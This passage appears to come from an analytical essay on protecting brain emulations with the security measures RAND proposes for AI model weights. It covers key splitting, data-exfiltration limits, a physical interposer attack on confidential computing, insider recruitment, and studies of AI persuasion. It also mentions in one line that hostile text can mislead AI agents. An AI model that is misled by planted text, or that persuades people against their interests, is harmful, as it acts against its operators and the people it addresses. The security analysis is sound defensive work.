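RAND's security levels require several people to approve a new copy of the weights, but procedures and software enforce that rule, and an attacker who takes over the software may bypass it. If the key is split among custodians, there is no complete key to steal until enough of them cooperate. Before being scanned, a person might choose five custodians, such as a sister, a lawyer, a doctor, a court and the host, and let any three of them open the scan. The host could not start the emulation alone, and the scan would still be readable if the sister died. Three dishonest custodians could still open it, as could anyone who kept a copy of the key after the custodians reassembled it.

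Requiring several custodians to unlock the data works for a stored scan because people would rarely need to open it. A running emulation needs its data all the time. Once the custodians had unlocked the scan, its contents would be in the memory of thousands of chips, and the host would not need the custodians again to keep the emulation running. The custodians could insist on approving every later restart or new copy. They could also make the key expire each week, but then the person could be left paused if two or three custodians were hard to reach.

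Cryptographers can split a whole computation in a similar way, so that several hosts each work on shares that mean nothing by themselves, but the hosts must exchange messages throughout. A detailed brain simulation advances in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond, and a signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If the hosts were that far apart, even one message per step would make the emulation run at least 50 times slower than a living brain.

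### Limiting what can leave

A limit on outgoing data would protect a running emulation much better than it protects a model, because a larger file takes longer to steal. At 100 megabits a second, an ordinary broadband speed, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 44 hours. Copying a four-petabyte emulation, which is 2,000 times larger, would take about ten years.

| Outgoing traffic | Speed | Time to copy a 2-terabyte model | Time to copy a 4-petabyte emulation |
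|---|---|---|---|
| Text for a million users at once | 1.6 gigabits a second | 2.8 hours | 7.6 months |
| Broadband connection | 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 10 years |
| One high-definition video call | 4 megabits a second | 46 days | 250 years |
| One voice call | 32 kilobits a second | 16 years | 32,000 years |

The first row assumes that each user receives about 200 characters a second. At that rate, a popular model's legitimate traffic is large enough to hide the theft of its weights, which is why companies struggle to limit its output. An emulation would produce only one person's speech and video. If its virtual room ran on the same protected machines, little else would have to leave them.

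At SL4, RAND suggests limiting output to 5% of the file's size per year. For the two-terabyte model, that is about 25 kilobits a second, enough to serve text to about 16 people at once. For the emulation, it is about 50 megabits a second, enough for a dozen video calls, so the host could set a much stricter limit without the emulated person noticing. A company may have to trim a model's output to stay under such a limit, but would not have to trim an emulation's. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, for instance, removing the model's written reasoning from its answers.

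It would be a mistake to apply a fixed data allowance meant for weights to an emulation without adjusting it for size. One of RAND's examples for SL3 gives fifty researchers a gigabyte a month each. That total of 50 gigabytes would cover about 28 hours of video calls a month, which is not much for someone who has no other way to see friends. Such a tight limit would also add little security.

The ten-year figure is for stealing the whole emulation. If a thief could shrink it tenfold, as RAND assumes for models, the ten years would become one. The theft would still take 25 years if the transfer were limited to the speed of a single video call. A thief who already had an old copy might need only the parts that had changed since. Nobody knows how much a mind could be compressed before it stopped being the same person, and a thief might be satisfied with a damaged copy.

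A limit on the network also doesn't stop anyone from carrying drives out of the building. Drives that hold more than 100 terabytes each are already on sale. Forty of them would hold a whole emulation and fit in a suitcase, and a machine writing to all of them at once, at three gigabytes a second each, could fill them in about nine hours.

The host would also have good reasons to store copies of the emulation on drives. Large clusters break down often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, when it trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100 chips. An emulation on a similar cluster would need frequent saved states to avoid losing hours of the person's life, and each one would be another complete copy for the inventory. Sending a backup to another city over the limited connection would take years, so it would have to travel by road on encrypted drives,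 as Thiergart and colleagues require for large transfers of weights. Those deliveries might well become the easiest target for thieves.

Information can also get out through conversation. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019, from recordings in 17 languages, that human speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. At that rate, reciting a two-terabyte model would take 13,000 years, which is why RAND is comfortable letting engineers work freely with weights in a closed room. Reciting a 256-bit key would take about seven seconds at the same rate, or perhaps half a minute if it were read aloud as 64 random letters and digits. The host should therefore make sure that an emulation never learns a key, including the key to its own saved states. But the host can't prevent the emulation from knowing what the person knew before the scan, such as an employer's plans or a friend's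 secrets.

### Keeping the host out

Disk encryption stops helping once the emulation starts, because ordinary chips can compute only on decrypted data. Confidential computing, which SL4 requires for weights, keeps the decrypted data inside the chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how current hardware does this. The main processor encrypts the program's memory with keys unavailable to the operating system and the cloud company's software. The graphics chips, which do most of the calculation, start in a matching protected mode. The hardware then encrypts traffic between the processor and the graphics chips, and among the graphics chips.

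A distant owner needs proof that the machine works like this before sending it anything secret, and attestation provides it. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and certifies the signing keys derived from it. When a protected program loads, the chip computes a hash of the program and signs it, along with details of the chip's configuration. The owner checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the hash matches the approved program, and only then sends the decryption key. The custodians of a split key could run the same check and send their shares only to chips that pass.

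An AI company mainly wants to keep outsiders and disloyal staff away from its weights. An emulated person might need protection from the company that runs the machines, since anyone who could read or write the chips' memory could copy or alter the person. Under confidential computing, the approved program would release only speech, video and encrypted saved states. In principle, this would give the person some privacy from that company.

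Remote attestation would not cover everything the host could do. The hash identifies a program and perhaps its starting data. That is enough for weights, which don't change, but an emulation would differ from its starting data within seconds, and a later hash could not distinguish learning from tampering. The host would also control the electricity and whatever reached the person's senses from outside the protected program. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) points out that the hardware also can't protect data from vulnerable code running inside it. The code that simulates neurons might be short enough to audit thoroughly, but the code for a virtual world with graphics and network connections would be much longer.

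It is uncertain how much confidential mode would slow down an emulation. *πCreds* (2026) notes that many language-model workloads slow down very little in this mode, because most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the main processor and the graphics chips. An emulation might slow down more, since its neurons would constantly send signals between tens of thousands of chips, and the hardware would have to encrypt all that traffic.

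Encrypted traffic also reveals which chips are busy and when. If the program updated a synapse only when a signal arrived, an observer might be able to tell when the person was asleep or frightened. RAND's SL5 addresses a similar leak by making a model take the same time to produce every answer. An emulation could send dummy signals at a constant rate, but it would then lose much of the saving in computation that makes it practical to run.

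### Attacks on confidential computing

These protections are much weaker against someone who can open the server. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack made public in October 2025. They built an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its socket and records all the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Theirs cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, and they assembled it with tweezers and a soldering iron.

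The recorded data were encrypted, but the server chips always encrypted the same value at the same memory address to the same scrambled text. The team could therefore compile a dictionary of scrambled values whose meaning they knew, record the chip as it signed something, and look up its secret key piece by piece. With a key from a fully updated Intel machine, they could sign false attestations for any computer. They also used a certificate from a different machine to pass Nvidia's attestation check while running AI software with no protection.

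Intel has indicated that it can't correct the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Both major manufacturers, Intel and AMD, exclude physical attacks from what their products promise to stop. Intel (2025) repeated this when the research came out, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that AMD plans no fix. Guarding the building helps against physical attacks, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's Milan server processors, an older generation.

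The interposer requires physical access, so the remaining defence is to check where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identity number of every chip it manages. The data's owner would check this certificate as well as the usual attestation, adding about five milliseconds. A thief could then no longer pass off a server in a garage as one in a guarded data centre.

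This would suit weights, because the company guarding the data centre usually owns them or works for their owner. It would not help an emulated person whose host was the attacker. Sakurai assumes that the organisation is trustworthy and leaves out attackers who can reach its machines, which a host always can. Independent inspectors on site might help, as might the tamper protection that Thiergart and colleagues want in AI chips. It could erase sensitive data when someone opens a chip, but for a running emulation that would also erase everything since the last saved state.

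### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted, which would remove the need to trust the chips with the person's data. A server could receive an encrypted 4 and an encrypted 5, add them, and return a result that the owner decrypts as 9, without learning any of the three numbers. *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), from the hobbyist newsletter Dragonsphere Report, suggested this protection so that nobody could trap emulations in simulated hells. A reader who had built a prototype encrypted neural network replied that the method either restricts which calculations can be done or takes impossibly long.

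Brain simulation is particularly poorly suited to these encryption schemes. Many of them handle addition and multiplication well but comparisons badly, and simulating a neuron requires comparing its voltage with a threshold to determine whether it fires. Encryption also hides which synapses are active, so the computer can't skip the silent ones. It would have to update every synapse at every step, which takes hundreds of thousands of chips even without encryption.

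The encryption would typically slow computation by a factor of between a thousand and a million. If an emulation needed 200,000 chips to run at normal speed without encryption, a 10,000-fold slowdown would raise that to two billion chips, costing $4 billion an hour at $2 per chip per hour. On the original 200,000 chips, a single day of the person's life would take 27 years. Specialised hardware could reduce the slowdown considerably, but even a thousandfold reduction would leave the cost at $4 million an hour.

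The most practical homomorphic schemes also depend on structured lattices, and Anthropic's papers made the company less confident in that kind of mathematics. According to The Block, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded by urging researchers to find other foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

Even an efficient and unbreakable version would not provide the protection hoped for in the newsletter. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without revealing the data to it. A thief who took the encrypted emulation and the public keys used in the calculation could therefore run the person without being able to read their thoughts, and could invent everything the person saw and heard.

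## Which weight protections would harm the emulated person?

RAND wrote its measures for AI companies to apply to their own models. The company decides who may copy the weights, who holds the keys and when to wipe a machine. A weights file doesn't suffer when its owner locks it up or deletes it, so it needs no protection from those decisions. An emulated person could suffer a great deal from them, so some anti-theft measures would need changing, and the person might also need protection from whoever applies them.

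### Whose security it is

An emulation might involve three parties with different aims. A research institute might own the scan, a cloud company might host it, and the person would be running on the company's chips. The institute would want nobody else to have a copy. The host would want to avoid a scandal and keep the institute's business. The person would want to stay alive, have some privacy, see friends and be able to move elsewhere. The sealed devices that RAND allows at SL5 would suit the institute well, but a person inside one could never move elsewhere.

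Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, wrote that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change an emulation, or copy it without its noticing, and that its survival would depend on hardware it might not control. He proposed strict privacy protection, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware, which he considered in a sense the person's body. He also thought encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware might help. RAND recommends similar technology for weights, but puts the AI company in control of it. Few emulated people could afford to own their hardware. At the rental prices estimated earlier, running one emulation for a year would cost between $175 million and $700 million.

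*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) builds on Sandberg's account. It starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which you are vulnerable to someone if you need something to flourish, only they can supply it, and they are free to withhold it. Chomanski treats this as the extreme case and makes each condition a matter of degree, so you are less vulnerable if there are more independent suppliers, you need the thing less, or the supplier is less free to refuse. An emulation would need computation to exist at all, so its vulnerability could be reduced only by adding suppliers or limiting their freedom to refuse.

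Chomanski uses a story about a genie to test whether it is wrong to make someone so vulnerable. The genie offers a man, Balthasar, the chance to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with good prospects. But the child's body will contain an indestructible device that lets Balthasar alone change the child's mood, intelligence and personality, or kill the child. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world always does what justice requires, but clearly wrong if people there enjoy cruelty. In the real world, the answer depends on how well institutions can stop people in Balthasar's position from abusing their power.

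Followers of the philosopher Philip Pettit would probably object to the first case, because on his view a person whom a kind master could kill at will is unfree even if the master never does it. If Chomanski is right, a host that reliably behaves well is good enough, but if Pettit is right, the host should not have the button at all, which favours measures such as splitting the key among custodians.

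Chomanski doesn't expect a single official protector to solve the problem, because its staff would be as imperfect as the scientists they supervised. He cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and notes that nobody has a workable way to measure how well research ethics boards protect their subjects. He prefers competing protectors. Emulated people would earn money and pay protection agencies, which would look for badly treated emulations because each one would be a potential customer. Alternatively, emulated people could choose their citizenship, and governments would compete for their taxes. In both cases, they could leave a bad protector without relying on anyone's goodwill.

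This is explicitly a sketch, and the cost of early emulations is a serious problem for it. Someone who needs at least $175 million a year to stay running is unlikely to have money left for a protection agency. Hosts would compete for the business of whoever paid the bill, which might be the institute. A paused person also couldn't look for a better protector. Chomanski discusses a similar problem for emulated animals, which couldn't sign contracts, and suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule could cover people whom a host had paused, though he doesn't propose this.

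### Would more hosts be safer?

Chomanski writes about agencies and jurisdictions, but his argument seems to apply to hosts as well. The strongest objection is that more hosts would give thieves more places to attack. RAND warns that weights can be stolen from an otherwise secure company if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. If each host has a 2% chance each year of losing its data to a thief, a person with copies on five hosts has an almost 10% annual risk that at least one is stolen, compared with 2% on a single host. The risk is higher if one of the five is careless.

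However, a person can have a choice of hosts without leaving a copy with each one. If the person lives with one host at a time and the others only have spare capacity, the annual risk of theft stays near 2%, plus any risk the moves add. The risk rises if former hosts keep their copies, so competition between hosts would make theft more likely unless each host reliably deleted its copy when the person left. The 2% also covers only theft by outsiders. If the host itself is abusive, stronger security makes things worse, and being able to leave might be the person's only protection.

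Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour making emulation technology open, but their conclusion is similarly conditional. They think openness would make emulations safer if the computers that run them can be kept secure, but might be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Their question concerns scientific methods and software, so applying this condition to the number of hosts is an inference. It seems to hold there too, because an emulated person gains little from a choice of hosts if thieves can break into all of them.

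Competition could also lower standards. Chomanski worries that jurisdictions might attract emulation research by narrowing what counts as abuse, and says he isn't sure how to solve this. A few hosts held to the same minimum standard would probably be safer than a monopoly or an open market. That would bring back a central authority to set the standard, but an emulated person could still leave a host that the authority failed to control.

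### Isolation

In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that some AI safety measures would be ethically troubling if used on humans or other animals. Their concerns include constraint, deception, surveillance, alteration, suffering and death. They were writing about AI systems that might have interests. On the assumption made here, an emulated person certainly would have interests, and several weight protections would raise the same concerns.

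If a host kept an emulation on the kind of isolated network that SL5 allows for weights, and provided no other company, the person would be in solitary confinement without having committed a crime. The Nelson Mandela Rules, the United Nations minimum standards for treating prisoners, define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. They prohibit it indefinitely or for more than 15 consecutive days, so a host that followed SL5 literally would break them in the third week. Even shorter periods must be a last resort and subject to independent review.

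The rules were written for people who all experience time at the same rate, which emulations might not. An emulation that ran ten times faster than a living brain would experience 15 days alone in 36 hours. One that ran 50 times slower would experience only about seven hours in 15 days, but its friends would have gone two weeks without hearing from it. So a host should probably count time on both clocks and apply whichever limit comes first. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on a talk by Sandberg, raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time, so that it can interact properly with the rest of society.

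Most of this harm is avoidable. The limits on outgoing data discussed earlier would still allow video calls, and SL5 allows outside connections for uses critical to production. A host could count human contact as one of those uses. If that seemed too risky, visitors, such as a sister, could talk to the emulation at a terminal in the building. Like the engineers in RAND's closed room, they could carry very little out in their heads. Other emulations on the same isolated network could also provide company. A language model probably wouldn't count as human contact, even if it conversed well.

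SL5 lets nobody use the system alone, so every visitor would have a chaperone. The Mandela Rules require that prisoners can consult a lawyer in full confidentiality; staff may watch these meetings but not listen. The rules also let prisoners talk to an inspector with no staff present. A host could meet both requirements by putting the visitor's terminal in a soundproof room with a window and keeping the equipment outside the room.

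### Monitoring

RAND's monitoring gets stricter as the security level (SL) rises. At SL3, security staff read a sample of what goes in and out, while software scans for unusual traffic and blocks suspicious queries. At SL4, every communication must match one of a small set of well-understood behaviours, and anything else raises an alert. Logs go to hardware where nobody can edit them.

An AI company can list most of what its model's connections should be doing, but a person's activities are harder to list. An anomaly detector would flag an emulated person who learned Finnish, started an argument with an old friend or fell in love, and its logs would permanently record the event.

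Two other measures would interfere with what the person said or heard. SL3 includes a filter that blocks hostile inputs before they reach the model. Applied to a person, it would censor the messages they received. At SL4, the company randomly modifies the model's outputs so that outsiders can't use them to work out its weights. It either adds a little noise or passes the outputs through another network that rewrites them. Noise that amounted to faint static on a phone call would do no harm, but software that rewrote a person's sentences would make them appear to say things they hadn't said. The host should rule out such rewriting, particularly because listeners couldn't tell it had happened.

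A host could also read the person's thoughts from the chips, which is closer monitoring than RAND had reason to suggest. The Gizmodo article proposes a right to conceal one's internal mental states. Confidential computing could partly enforce such a right.

The most useful fix is to measure the amount of outgoing data without reading its contents. A data limit works whether or not a conversation is encrypted, and a voice call transmits data far too slowly to carry an emulation out. The host could leave calls to lawyers, doctors and inspectors encrypted and still limit their size. It could no longer catch a short secret, such as a password, which is another reason to keep keys away from the person. For calls to friends and family, the Mandela Rules allow necessary supervision, but an innocent person has a stronger claim to privacy than a prisoner.

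### Lost keys and erased memory

A company that lost an irrecoverable SL5 key might have to pay to train a model again. For an emulated person whose brain the scan destroyed, the same loss would mean death or something very close to it.

Splitting the key among several custodians would greatly reduce this risk. In the earlier arrangement, any three of five custodians can open the file. If each has a 5% chance of losing their share over ten years, the chance that at least three do, leaving the file unreadable, is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single keyholder. If each also has a 5% chance of turning dishonest, the chance that at least three do is again about 0.12%. Both figures assume that the custodians fail independently, so they shouldn't all use the same bank vault or belong to the same family.

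Some people might still prefer a key that nobody could recover. A person who feared being run and tortured by a thief more than they feared death could reasonably accept a higher chance of permanent loss. But that would have to be the person's own choice, because a host that made it for them would be risking their life to protect its property.

Hardware that erases its contents when someone opens it poses a similar problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a software version for sensitive research, in which working copies become unreadable after a set time, when a project ends or when they lose contact with the network. A person stored that way could die because of a network outage. An attacker who only wanted to kill the person could do so by setting off the protection.

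False alarms would be a constant danger on so many machines. At the rate Meta reported for its 16,000-chip cluster, interruptions would occur about 2,800 times a year. If the sensors mistook one in a thousand for tampering, they would erase the person's memory on the chips nearly three times a year. If the last saved state was five minutes old, the loss would be like a minor concussion, but a loss of six months would destroy friendships and knowledge the person might value highly.

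Locking the data would be better than destroying it. While running, each chip could keep writing an encrypted copy of its part of the emulation to a drive, under a key that the custodians could rebuild. When a sensor detected tampering, the chip would erase only its memory and its copy of the key. If each chip had a drive that could write three gigabytes a second, saving 80 gigabytes would take about half a minute, so in principle the person would never have to lose more than about a minute. The attacker would get a drive full of encrypted data, which is worse for the person than leaving nothing behind, but much better than dying whenever a sensor failed.

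### When the system is down

SL5 puts security before availability, so a broken system could stay down for a long time. A company would lose revenue, but the model would be unharmed.

An emulated person wouldn't feel a clean pause, because their experience would resume where it stopped, but they might miss a daughter's wedding, a court deadline or the last months of a parent's life. A partial failure could be worse. If the chips that simulated the person's eyes and ears stopped while the rest kept running, the person would be awake in silence and darkness until somebody was allowed to fix the chips. The host should therefore pause an emulation as soon as its senses or body fail.

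The rule would also let a host that wanted to save money or silence a complaint describe a pause as a security measure. At $80,000 an hour, each day's pause would save the host almost $2 million. Emulated people would need a limit on how long any pause could last, and the host would have to notify someone independent when one began. When the limit was reached, the host would have to resume the emulation, move it or justify the delay to a court. The Mandela Rules offer a precedent, because they let a relative, or anyone else who knows about the case, complain on behalf of a prisoner who can't.

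### Decoys and test thefts

RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server, with an alarm that sounds if anyone opens it. Many of its experts thought that such decoys didn't work. A host that used a real emulation as bait would expose a person to kidnapping in order to detect a thief. Well-encrypted data look like random numbers, so a file of random numbers about as large as the real file would serve as a decoy instead.

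Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a different way to trace leaks, in which each team receives a slightly altered version of a secret document. If a version leaks, the company can tell which team it came from. The equivalent for an emulation would be to give each stored copy a slightly different memory. This would alter a person's memory of their past for the host's convenience, and if someone later restarted that copy, the person would live with the false memory. The host could instead mark the encrypted container. This would be a weaker way to trace a leak, because a thief could remove the marks after decrypting the file, but it wouldn't alter the person.

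SL4 also calls for test thefts, in which software inside the protected area tries to copy itself and contact the internet, and a human team looks for other ways to get data out. A test with a real emulation could put a second copy of the person somewhere insecure. If the testers started that copy to show that it worked, they would have created someone they then had to keep or delete. A dummy file of the same size would test the cables, drives and guards just as well.

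### Living on site

The most restrictive rules for staff are those Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose for their highest level. Employees may have to live on site or next door, partly to limit unsupervised contact with outsiders and allow more continuous oversight. The company restricts their travel and may ban some destinations. Anyone who moves between the most sensitive projects may have to observe a cooling-off period.

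An emulated person would live under stricter conditions than a human employee. They would always be on site, all their contact with others would pass through the host's equipment, and they could travel only if somebody moved their data. A human employee who couldn't stand such rules could resign and go home, though some restrictions might still apply. An emulation who resigned would still be in the building and could leave only if the host allowed their data to be moved.

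### Consent and witness protection

People sometimes agree to severe restrictions for their own safety. The US Witness Security Program, which the US Marshals Service has run since 1971, protects people whose lives are in danger because they testified against organised criminals, terrorists and others. According to the Marshals Service's *Witness Security*, witnesses and their families typically receive new identities, money for basic living expenses and medical care, and sometimes help finding work. Marshals guard them around the clock in high-threat settings such as trials. The investigating agency, the prosecutor, the Marshals Service and the Justice Department all vet candidates, and the Justice Department makes the final decision.

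Under the U.S. Code (2023), the Attorney General must sign a memorandum of understanding with each person before protecting them, and a witness must agree in it to testify in exchange for protection. Every adult in the family signs a separate agreement, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §3521*, a summary of the law. If someone seriously breaks the agreement, the Attorney General may end the protection after giving notice and reasons, and no court can review the decision.

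The U.S. Marshals Service's *2026 Overview* (2026) reports that the programme had protected almost 19,300 people by 2026. The agency also reports that nobody who followed its guidelines has ever been harmed or killed, though it runs the programme itself and its claim leaves out anyone who broke the rules. The programme depends heavily on the people it protects, because marshals don't follow a family around an ordinary town for years, and one phone call to an old friend could give away the address. The government therefore has to offer terms that witnesses will keep to, and a witness who finds life under a new name unbearable can, in practice, leave.

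A host could keep an emulation hidden without the emulation's cooperation, by blocking its phone calls or never giving it a phone. That would remove the host's main reason to offer tolerable terms, even though it might look like better security. The penalty for breaking the rules of witness protection doesn't carry over either. A witness who loses protection is in danger but still has a body and can flee, whereas an emulation that lost its host's services would stop. A contract that let the host end those services without court review would give the host the power to kill, which is roughly Balthasar's position.

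It is also unclear who could consent. The person whose brain is scanned could sign an agreement beforehand. Chomanski thinks this would make things easier if emulation preserves personal identity, because people could choose their protectors before the procedure. If it doesn't, the emulation is a new person who never signed the agreement, despite remembering doing so. Even if identity is preserved, nobody can know in advance what such a life would be like, and it might last for centuries. An agreement would mean more if the emulation could renew or refuse it periodically, such as after the first month and then every year. To have a real choice, the emulation would need somewhere else to go if it refused.

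### A way out

Weight protections designed to stop several petabytes from leaving a building would also hinder an emulated person who wanted to change hosts, because the move would require transferring that much data. Under SL4's suggested limit of 5% of the file's size per year, the move would take 20 years. Under SL5's limit of 50 gigabytes a month, moving a four-petabyte emulation would take about 6,700 years.

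Raising these limits for everyone who wanted to leave would defeat their purpose. A separate exit that opened only rarely would be safer. Companies already need something similar for weights when they set up new data centres. But applying RAND's approval rule for full copies to an emulation would let the host veto the person's departure. Approval should instead come from people whom neither the current host nor the new one controls, such as the custodians of the key. They could delay a move to check it, but could refuse it only with evidence that the request was forged or made under pressure.

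The person would also have to reach the custodians before the host learned of the request, because the host could pause the emulation. Regular private conversations with one of the custodians would help, since the custodian would ask questions if the person missed one. The custodians would then check that the new host's machines were genuine and properly guarded, and that the person knew where they were going and who would pay.

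On the day of the move, the old host would pause the emulation and write it, encrypted, to drives, which would take about nine hours. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already require two people to accompany sensitive transfers and to check the media and the contents before and after. The new host would load the data, confirm that its hash matched, and start the emulation once the custodians released the key. If the journey took a few hours, the person would lose about a day.

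The old host should keep its copy, paused, until the person is running safely at the new one, because a damaged drive could otherwise kill them. Someone would then have to make sure the old copy was gone. A host can't prove it has deleted a file, but if the emulation had only ever existed there in encrypted form, the custodians could destroy their shares of the old key, leaving the host with unreadable data. This would fail if the host had already broken into its own chips and made a readable copy, as the attacks on confidential computing described earlier suggest it could.

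Any exit would also give attackers a new target. They might bribe the custodians, forge the person's request, or pose as a host with better terms. *United States Federal Witness Protection Program*, an encyclopedia article, cites a 2009 news report that a deputy marshal was guilty of leaking information to the mob, so even a programme with a very good record has had dishonest staff. A waiting period of a few weeks and a second interview by someone new would catch some of these attempts, but would do less against an attacker who had convinced the person that leaving was a good idea.

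## Can an emulated person be persuaded or forced to help attackers?

A disgruntled engineer can help a thief copy a model's weights, but the weights themselves can't help anyone. An emulated person would be both the thing the thief wanted and an insider who could help to take it. They might help willingly, under pressure or without realising it, while the host still controlled the machines. (AI agents have a related weakness, because hostile text in a web page or an email can mislead them into acting against their operators.)

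An emulated person who lets a rival copy them may be trying to escape a bad host, which wouldn't be a betrayal. A security team that recorded such an escape as an insider attack would be treating it like the theft of weights by an engineer, who takes something that belongs to the employer. But the rival might be lying about what would happen next, so even a kind host would have reason to worry.

### What the person could give away

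If the host limited outgoing data and kept its keys secret from an emulated person, they couldn't send out a copy of themselves or unlock one. They could still give an attacker useful information. After a few months they would probably know the engineers' names, which engineers were unhappy, when maintenance usually happened and how the custodians checked a request. They would also remember whatever the original person knew before the scan.

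An emulated person could also do things for an attacker. The software for their virtual world would run inside the same protected program as their mind, and an attacker who knew of a flaw in it might only need someone inside to open a particular file, just as employees are tricked into opening email attachments. The person could also ask the custodians to approve a move or a new copy, and a custodian who was their sister would trust that request more than one from a stranger. If the host employed the person as a programmer, an attacker could try to use whatever access came with the job through them.

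### Bribes, threats and planted volunteers

RAND lists five ways to attack an organisation through its people: bribes and cooperation, extortion, candidate placement, organisational leverage, and access that the organisation approves. Applying the list to an emulation is an inference.

The obvious bribe to offer an emulated person would be computing time. An attacker might also offer freedom from the host, or a second copy elsewhere as insurance against deletion. Few attackers could afford to run an emulation for long, but they could still promise to. Unlike an employee, who can count the cash before handing over a file, an emulated person would have to let the attacker copy them first and would find out only afterwards whether the offer was real.

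RAND points out that recruiters can pretend to be anyone and fit their story to the target's beliefs. A person who thinks emulations should be free might hear from a recruiter posing as a charity that rescues them.

An outsider trying to extort an emulated person couldn't physically hurt them on a guarded machine, but could threaten a living relative, such as a daughter. The outsider could also claim to have a stolen copy of the person and threaten to torment it. The person could test this claim by asking about a childhood memory they had never told anyone. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the copy existed, but a refusal to answer wouldn't rule it out.

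A corrupt employee of the host could make much more direct threats, such as to cut off the person's senses or delete their saved states. According to RAND, recruiters also create their own leverage by talking someone into a small forbidden act and then threatening to report it. An emulated person might pass on an engineer's name as a favour, and the recruiter might then warn them that the host would shut them down if it found out.

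In candidate placement, a spy agency trains someone before they apply for a sensitive job. Here, the agency could have its agent volunteer for scanning. This would be slow and expensive, but every copy of the emulation would start out with the agent's loyalties. Defenders would therefore have to vet volunteers before the scan, though one thorough check would cover all the copies until their experiences changed them.

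Organisational leverage means gaining power over the company that hosts the emulation, for instance through an investment that looks innocent. An attacker who paid the emulation's running costs could threaten to stop, which would give both the host and the emulated person strong reasons to cooperate. Executives might also secretly let an outsider question the person, and the host's own defences would not prevent that.

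### Why people turn

The best available evidence on motives comes from spies. For *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) used public sources to study 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences. About 58% of those whose route into spying was known had volunteered. Of the 27 recruits who began in 1990 or later, friends or relatives brought in 11 and foreign intelligence services brought in 16.

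| Main or only motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total people | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Divided loyalties here means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, and ingratiation means wanting to please someone. Most people in the latest group had several motives, and the researchers had to decide which was the main one. Herbig calls this a subjective judgement, partly because spies tend to describe their motives in a flattering way after being caught.

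Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, had several motives for passing information to Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman secretly working for China. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and offered him a share in a future consulting firm. Bergersen thought the information was going to Taiwan. He wanted money and a better career, but he also wanted to please a generous friend.

Most of these motives could apply to an emulated person. Money would buy the computing time they need to stay alive. They might feel more loyalty to other emulations than to their host. A person with little company might do a great deal for a stranger who was kind to them, so isolating an emulated person for security could make them easier to recruit. And since more than half of the spies volunteered, a host that watched only for outside recruiters would miss an emulated person who approached the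 attackers first.

The low figure for coercion may not apply to emulated people. Foreign agencies find it hard to threaten Americans who live in the United States, but RAND cites accusations that Russia recruited Ukrainian intelligence officers by threatening to kill their families. An emulated person who depended on one company to keep running might be easier to coerce than almost anyone in Herbig's data. The data also can't show how likely an unhappy person is to become disloyal, because they leave out unhappy people who stayed loyal.

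### How well AI systems persuade people

A recruiter could use an AI system to persuade the emulated person. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. That increase would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Without the personal information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

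Later work found that personal information mattered much less. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 models argue for political positions in conversations with almost 77,000 British adults. Tailoring the arguments to the individual never added more than one point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But these models knew only a few facts about each person. A thief with an old copy of an emulation could learn far more, or even rehearse arguments on it.

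*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders and found that the results varied widely with the circumstances. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later tested AI against a much stronger group of humans, 56 elite debaters who included four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 12.9.

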